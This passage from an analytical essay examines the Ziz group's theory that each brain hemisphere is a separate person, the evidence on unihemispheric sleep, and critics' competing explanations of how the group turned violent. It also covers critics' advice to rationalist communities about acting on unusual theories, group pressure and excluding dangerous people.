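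Ziz's claim has a respectable precedent in the work of the philosopher Roland Puccetti, who argued in the 1970s that even an undivided brain contains two persons. He reasoned partly that people can survive the loss of either hemisphere, so each half must be enough for a person. This is weak evidence that an intact brain contains two. A small company might survive the departure of either half of its staff without having been two companies. Viliam makes a similar point with kidneys, which come in pairs so that a person can survive if one fails.

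Dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient has two or more distinct identities, gives Ziz even less support. According to *Two hemispheres*, most patients have two or three identities, and having up to ten is fairly common. Everyone has two hemispheres, so the numbers don't match, and the mismatch is larger in case series from the 1980s, which reported averages above ten. Viliam adds that an identity confined to one hemisphere would control only one arm and one leg. Each hemisphere has some control over muscles on its own side, but far too little for normal movement. Ziz therefore can't infer from multiple identities that each hemisphere houses a person. There could still be hemispheric persons of some other kind, but Ziz would need separate evidence for them.

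### Sleeping with half a brain

Ziz's circle looked for that evidence partly in debucketing but mainly in unihemispheric sleep. Zyga (2019) reports that birds, dolphins and whales can sleep with one hemisphere at a time, which lets migrating birds fly for days or weeks without stopping. Unihemispheric sleep is not known to occur in humans.

Human hemispheres can nevertheless sleep to different depths. Masako Tamaki, Yuka Sasaki and colleagues at Brown University studied why people sleep badly on their first night in a new place. Leisure Opportunities reported that they ran three experiments with 35 volunteers in total and measured brain activity on two nights a week apart. During deep sleep on the first night, one network in the left hemisphere stayed more active than its counterpart on the right. Science News' *Left brain stands guard while sleeping away from home* reports that people with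 more wakeful left hemispheres took longer to fall asleep, and that the difference between hemispheres had largely gone by the second night.

The volunteers were asleep in both hemispheres. Sleep was consistently lighter in the left, but this effect faded as they got used to the room. That falls far short of one hemisphere sleeping while the other holds a conversation, and nothing in the results suggests that the more wakeful hemisphere had a personality of its own.

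*Two hemispheres* criticizes the practice on anatomical grounds. In humans, each eye sends signals to both hemispheres, not just to the opposite one as many people believe. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the field of view from both eyes. Damage to the visual area of the right hemisphere can therefore blind a person to the left half of the view in both eyes.

The anatomy is correct, and it refutes any explanation in which each eye serves a single hemisphere. But Viliam goes too far in concluding that the practice couldn't work "even in principle". The anatomy doesn't show that the two hemispheres always sleep equally deeply, and the Brown experiments contradict that claim. It also has no bearing on whether the hemispheres are separate persons.

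It is also unclear whose practice the argument refutes. Viliam found no description of it by anyone in Ziz's circle and relied on Mojave's page. A commenter under *Two hemispheres* pointed out that Slimepriestess said in an interview that the page's author had invented the procedure. Tyre notes that Ziz wrote of using unihemispheric sleep, so the practice wasn't purely a critic's invention, even if the version on that page was. Neither Viliam nor Mojave cites a recording of brain waves during a session, which would show whether one hemisphere was asleep while the other was awake.

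The critics doubt the explanation more than they doubt that something happened to the people who tried it. Viliam guesses that social pressure and lack of sleep caused dissociation. Sleep loss impairs judgment and memory and makes people anxious, and an exhausted person who badly wants to save the world may accept a frightening story about an evil half, then start to play two roles, name them and sort personal traits between them until the roles feel like discoveries. Viliam admits to not having been there or talked with anyone who was. Mojave alleges, citing an unnamed informant, that the sessions and prolonged sleep loss contributed to one person's suicide.

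A commenter under *Two hemispheres* offered a less sinister version, in which the brain keeps an abstract model of what sort of person it belongs to, and that model could describe two people as easily as one. Someone who believes the two can't share memories might simply stop trying to recall the other's. Another commenter objected that a self-image is built from memories, and that where trauma causes dissociative identity disorder, a new personality may form to hold memories that don't fit the old one. If so, a change of self-description wouldn't be enough.

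Mojave concedes that nobody knows whether debucketing reveals a second person or produces one. If it reveals persons who were already there, people should find two whatever they had heard beforehand, but if suggestion creates them, someone told to expect three should find three. Ziz's recruits had heard that there were two, so their finding two is no evidence either way.

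## What the critics concluded about acting on unusual theories

Ziz's critics mostly agree that her conclusions were wrong, but they disagree about what other people who act on unusual theories should learn from this. Much of the argument took place in the comments on Habryka's post *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). EAs are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Habryka wanted to explain Ziz's circle together with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. A jury convicted its founder, the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud later that year.

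### Whether a theory is to blame for its misuse

Iceman, a commenter on LessWrong, offered the simple explanation that "taking ideas seriously isn't healthy". Rationalists praise people for taking ideas seriously, which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. Bankman-Fried had said publicly that one should keep accepting double-or-nothing bets as long as the odds are favorable. Suppose each bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling everything one has and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would take ten of these bets in a row, because the average result is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the starting sum, even though the chance of having anything left is 0.51^10, or about one in 840.

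Iceman saw the same pattern in Ziz. If a person believes that others are constantly simulating her to find out what sort of agent she is, she will react extremely to every slight, because each reaction shows them how she behaves.

Other commenters answered that neither person's conduct followed from the theory. Bankman-Fried had used FTX to rescue his failing trading firm, risking the larger business to save the smaller one. One commenter thought this was a terrible bet by any calculation of expected value. The same commenter couldn't see why someone who feared that AI companies would turn the future into a torture zone for animals would risk her whole group to take revenge on an associate's parents. The commenter assumed that the group had killed the couple. Prosecutors charged the couple's daughter three years later.

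Another reply argued more generally that a theory isn't responsible for errors in applying it, and that the more outlandish the error, the less of it the theory can explain. On this view, Ziz's "corrupted brand" of timeless decision theory doesn't discredit the original any more than the wellness author Deepak Chopra discredits quantum mechanics by invoking it to explain healing.

The comparison with Chopra is a good reply to anyone who infers from Ziz's conduct that FDT is false. But a century of experiments supports quantum mechanics whatever Chopra writes, while the case for FDT rests mostly on thought experiments. Philosophers such as Schwarz also reject FDT even when people apply it correctly.

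Another commenter granted that Ziz had misread the theory, but argued that people will always misinterpret theories sometimes. If their mistakes are more catastrophic than those of people who learn from experience and copy their neighbors, relying on theory is dangerous even when the theory is true. The commenter added that many sober theorists who say "the true theory wouldn't have recommended that" haven't found the error. Common sense protects them, because they expect a true theory not to contradict it so wildly.

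A decision that ends in ruin may not involve any error. The commenter imagined a financier who accepts an 89 percent chance of losing everything for an 11 percent chance of multiplying his empire by ten. On average he ends up with 0.11 × 10, or 1.1 times what he had, so the bet is rational if he values each extra dollar as much as the last. Someone replied that no human being values money that way, which would mean the financier was mistaken about his own values.

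This argument for caution is stronger than Iceman's because it doesn't depend on showing that decision theory led Ziz to violence. But it assumes that mistakes made by following a theory are worse than mistakes made by copying other people. Whole societies have gone to war and owned slaves because their neighbors did, and people who reasoned for themselves were among the first to object, so a fair comparison would have to include those cases.

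One opponent of the argument thought the causation ran the other way. In this view, grandiose people decide what they want to do and then come up with a theory to justify it, while stable people use theories all the time without incident. Ziz's threat against Salamon gives this some support, because Ziz says she didn't really believe in applying TDT between humans at the time. But *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan's August 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that members of the circle argued seriously and coherently for their version of decision theory long before any violence, so they can't have invented it afterward as an excuse. They could still have adopted it early because they already wanted to fight and it suited them.

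Another commenter pointed out that blaming only the misreading can shield any theory from criticism. The commenter's example was communists who say of every failed communist state that it wasn't truly communist. A defender who could say only that a true theory never leads to violence would be making the same kind of argument. To avoid this, a defender has to identify the mistake without relying on how things turned out. Yudkowsky can do so because his correction names a specific false belief about prediction, and the published version of FDT already made its advice depend on whether such prediction exists.

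### Group pressure, beliefs and politics

Habryka's leading guess is that people's desire to fit in matters more than their theories, though he gives this explanation a probability of no more than 50 percent. In his account, a group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible, and members gain respect by living up to it. If they feel insecure about their place, they compete to show greater devotion. Those who find the standard too demanding leave, so the remaining members are more extreme on average, and the standard rises again. Habryka calls the departures "evaporative cooling", because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

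He thinks the right incentives could move about 90 percent of people to extreme beliefs or violence. He cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 reached it. The experiments show that pressure can make ordinary people do terrible things, but that its effect depends heavily on whether anyone nearby objects.

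Group pressure could explain why the alleged violence fits Ziz's doctrine so poorly. According to Habryka, members can't observe the group's standard directly, so they guess what everyone else thinks it is and do things that look vaguely like it. An act that looks devoted can earn approval even if, on reflection, it contradicts the standard. Iceman's explanation accounts less well for the mismatch, because a person who really followed the theory should have noticed it.

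Group pressure is a less convincing explanation for Ziz herself, who set the standard that others tried to meet. Habryka allows that people with very atypical minds sometimes gain power in a group and create bad incentives, but that is a different cause. Brennan writes that the man charged with killing Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If so, pressure from her circle can't explain much of what prosecutors say he did either.

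Brennan, who knew many of the people involved, interviewed ten people connected with Ziz's circle and similar groups. One of these groups was Leverage Research, which developed its own theory of psychology and eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals. Another was Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader taught that people are inherently selfish and deceive themselves about it. Academics who study such groups often treat beliefs as rationalizations and attribute the groups' problems to isolation, sleep deprivation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups and that isolation made the problems worse.

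Brennan extends this conclusion to Ziz's circle and calls the evidence from the interviews and personal experience "unequivocal", despite having just conceded that anything written about the circle's internal life is speculative because it has no former members who could describe it. Former members of Leverage, by contrast, can report what they believed and how they acted on it. Brennan infers the motive for the attack on Lind and the Vermont shootout from beliefs that the group had held for years, and cites no statement by a defendant.

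One interviewee familiar with Ziz's circle described another way beliefs could lead to violence. People who think the fate of the world depends on them may treat every small event as hugely important. Large events then stop standing out, so a gunfight with the police feels no more exceptional than an argument about who washed the dishes. A belief in enormous stakes would be enough to cause this, without any decision theory.

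A rival explanation in the 2025 LessWrong thread was that radical veganism and anarchism caused the violence and the esoteric ideas contributed little. Someone who regards meat-eating as mass murder and the police as illegitimate already has reasons for violence that don't depend on theories about prediction or brain hemispheres. Tarleton objected that very few people who hold those political views kill anyone. Matrice Jacobine, another participant, replied by citing earlier militant groups.

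History partly supports Jacobine, since radical politics has led people to kill without help from unusual theories of choice. Anarchists assassinated King Umberto I of Italy in 1900 and President William McKinley in 1901. But Tarleton's objection is that such views rarely lead to killing, and a few examples don't change that. His objection applies equally to the alternative explanations, because very few people who accept FDT kill anyone, and most members of demanding groups don't either. Such a rare outcome probably needs several causes at once, and one small group provides too little evidence to tell which of them were necessary.

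A state of mind could be one of those causes. A_donor guessed that fear and altered states make people overestimate how closely others model them, though AprilSR doubted it. If A_donor is right, the misreading of decision theory resulted partly from such a state, and correcting it would have done little for someone still in that state. Brennan similarly suspects that the circle's meditation techniques and attempts at unihemispheric sleep made its members less able to reason.

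### Advice for individuals and communities

Viliam wanted rationalists to be more wary of drugs and of experiments on their own minds, and to exclude dangerous people sooner. Tyre answered that nothing Ziz did beforehand was a clear trigger for excluding her. Habryka disagreed and thought there had been clear triggers.

Both could be right, because a sign that looks damning afterward may have been common among harmless people. If one in 1,000 eccentric newcomers went on to become violent, and a warning sign appeared beforehand in 90 percent of them and in 5 percent of the others, about 51 of every 1,000 newcomers would show the sign. On average, fewer than one of those 51 would be dangerous. Such a sign could justify keeping an eye on someone but hardly a permanent ban. Past misconduct is a firmer basis for a ban. LessWrong's moderators gave some of Ziz's associates three-month bans for repeatedly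 posting off-topic material in a question-and-answer session with CFAR.

The rationalist movement also has no formal members, so it is unclear what it can exclude anyone from. One LessWrong user complained that rationalists have no list like a university's record of its professors and students, so they can't easily show that Ziz isn't one of them.

Brennan gives nearly the opposite advice. If someone's group is becoming dysfunctional, friends should keep up the relationship, have normal conversations and not make the person defend the group. Members of Leverage had to justify or apologize for it at parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with outsiders. Isolation is also a danger in Habryka's model, because a group that has lost its moderate members and its outside friends has nobody left to object. Exclusion can make a community's own events safer, but it would not have protected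 Lind, a landlord. The two kinds of advice are compatible if organizers bar a dangerous person from events while individual friends stay in contact.

Habryka recommends that individuals belong to more than one social group, avoid groups with steep differences in status, and be wary of secrecy, because people who can't describe their decisions to outsiders can't get them checked. He also advises against getting into insecure positions, but many of the people in these groups were already insecure when they joined. Brennan's interviewees described members who were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a place to sleep, and such people have few other groups to turn to.

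Critics disagree about whether odd language and customs are warning signs. Mojave saw a danger in the private jargon of Ziz's circle. In a reply to Habryka's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called titotal wrote that the wider movement already has several ingredients of a cult, including jargon, unusual rituals, shared houses and belief in an approaching apocalypse. Titotal did not consider the movement a cult, because it has no controlling leader and people can leave, but thought a bad leader in a group house could easily supply what is missing. Habryka replied that religions and universities are full of ritual and jargon and rarely drive anyone to extremes. Titotal answered that the trouble had clustered in the Bay Area, where these ingredients are most concentrated. That pattern is suggestive, but Bay Area rationalists also have high rents and great ambition, which Habryka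 counts among the causes of insecurity.

Habryka's answer is convincing about jargon in general, but a private vocabulary can do harm by keeping outsiders from criticizing an idea. Someone who doesn't know what "single good" means can't tell a friend that the idea is mistaken. Another user, Michael_PJ, made the related point that communities that discuss strange proposals on their merits may lose their "insane idea alarm". If a new leader wanted to run a house with quasi-military discipline, most people would simply leave, but a member of such a community might wonder whether it is a clever way to build effective teams.

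One proposal for restoring that alarm is to teach newcomers, before any exotic theory, that sound theories should "add up to normality", a phrase from the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Quantum mechanics, for example, must still predict that apples fall, however strange it is. For choices, the principle would mean that someone whose theory implies that she should fight the police to the death should suspect a mistake.

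A commenter under Habryka's post objected that normality can't be defined without a context. This is a serious problem in ethics, because normal practices have often been wrong. Ziz could point out that slavery was once normal and that killing animals for food still is. The rule is more useful if it applies mainly to harm. A strange argument might be good enough to change what someone eats or where she donates without being nearly good enough to justify hurting anyone.

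Brennan's advice is roughly that the longer and more abstract a chain of reasoning is, the less one should believe it, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent.

Brennan also suggests "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing certain things, such as murder, even with a really good argument for them. Unlike Yudkowsky's correction, an injunction protects people who can't find the flaw in their reasoning. Firm commitment is not enough by itself, since Ziz also believed in deciding in advance on rules that no later argument should change. But a rule against yielding may require a fight whenever someone else makes a demand, whereas anyone can obey a rule against murder by doing nothing.

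These critiques are compatible with acting on unusual beliefs. Brennan notes that rationalists were right about the COVID-19 pandemic while many others still said that masks didn't work, and that they were among the first to warn about AI. Their clearest successes concerned events in the outside world. The groups in Brennan's interviews likewise did better when they worked on something with an external measure of success, such as learning to program, and worse when they spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's psychology. Ten interviews can't show whether these discussions caused the groups' problems, because troubled groups may also talk about themselves more. Still, nobody in Ziz's circle could check whether a hemisphere was good the way programmers can quickly check whether their code runs.

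### Strange theories and ordinary testimony

Ziz's theories can also make critics too quick to reject her other claims. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter admitted dismissing most of what Ziz said about MIRI as delusion or manipulation because of her theory of hemispheres and phrases such as "collapse the timeline". After someone else confirmed that a meeting Ziz had described took place, and vaguely confirmed what it was about, the commenter decided that this "completely changes all the probabilities" and set out to reconsider the rest.

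The commenter was right to reconsider but probably overcorrected. Confirmation that a meeting happened is good evidence that Ziz didn't invent it, and some evidence that she reports events accurately. It is much weaker evidence that her conclusions from those events are right. Ziz also said Habryka suggested that posting her claims on LessWrong would be defamation, but he doesn't believe he said anything like that. Readers therefore have to check her claims one at a time.

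The commenter also treated the lack of an official explanation as weak evidence in Ziz's favor. But organizations often stay silent for legal reasons whether an accusation is true or false, so their silence is very little evidence either way.

Ziz's belief that the brain's two hemispheres can be separate people is a reason to distrust her reading of other people's hidden motives, including the motive she later saw behind Salamon's questions in 2016. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that Salamon asked those questions, since someone can be badly wrong about the brain and still remember events correctly.
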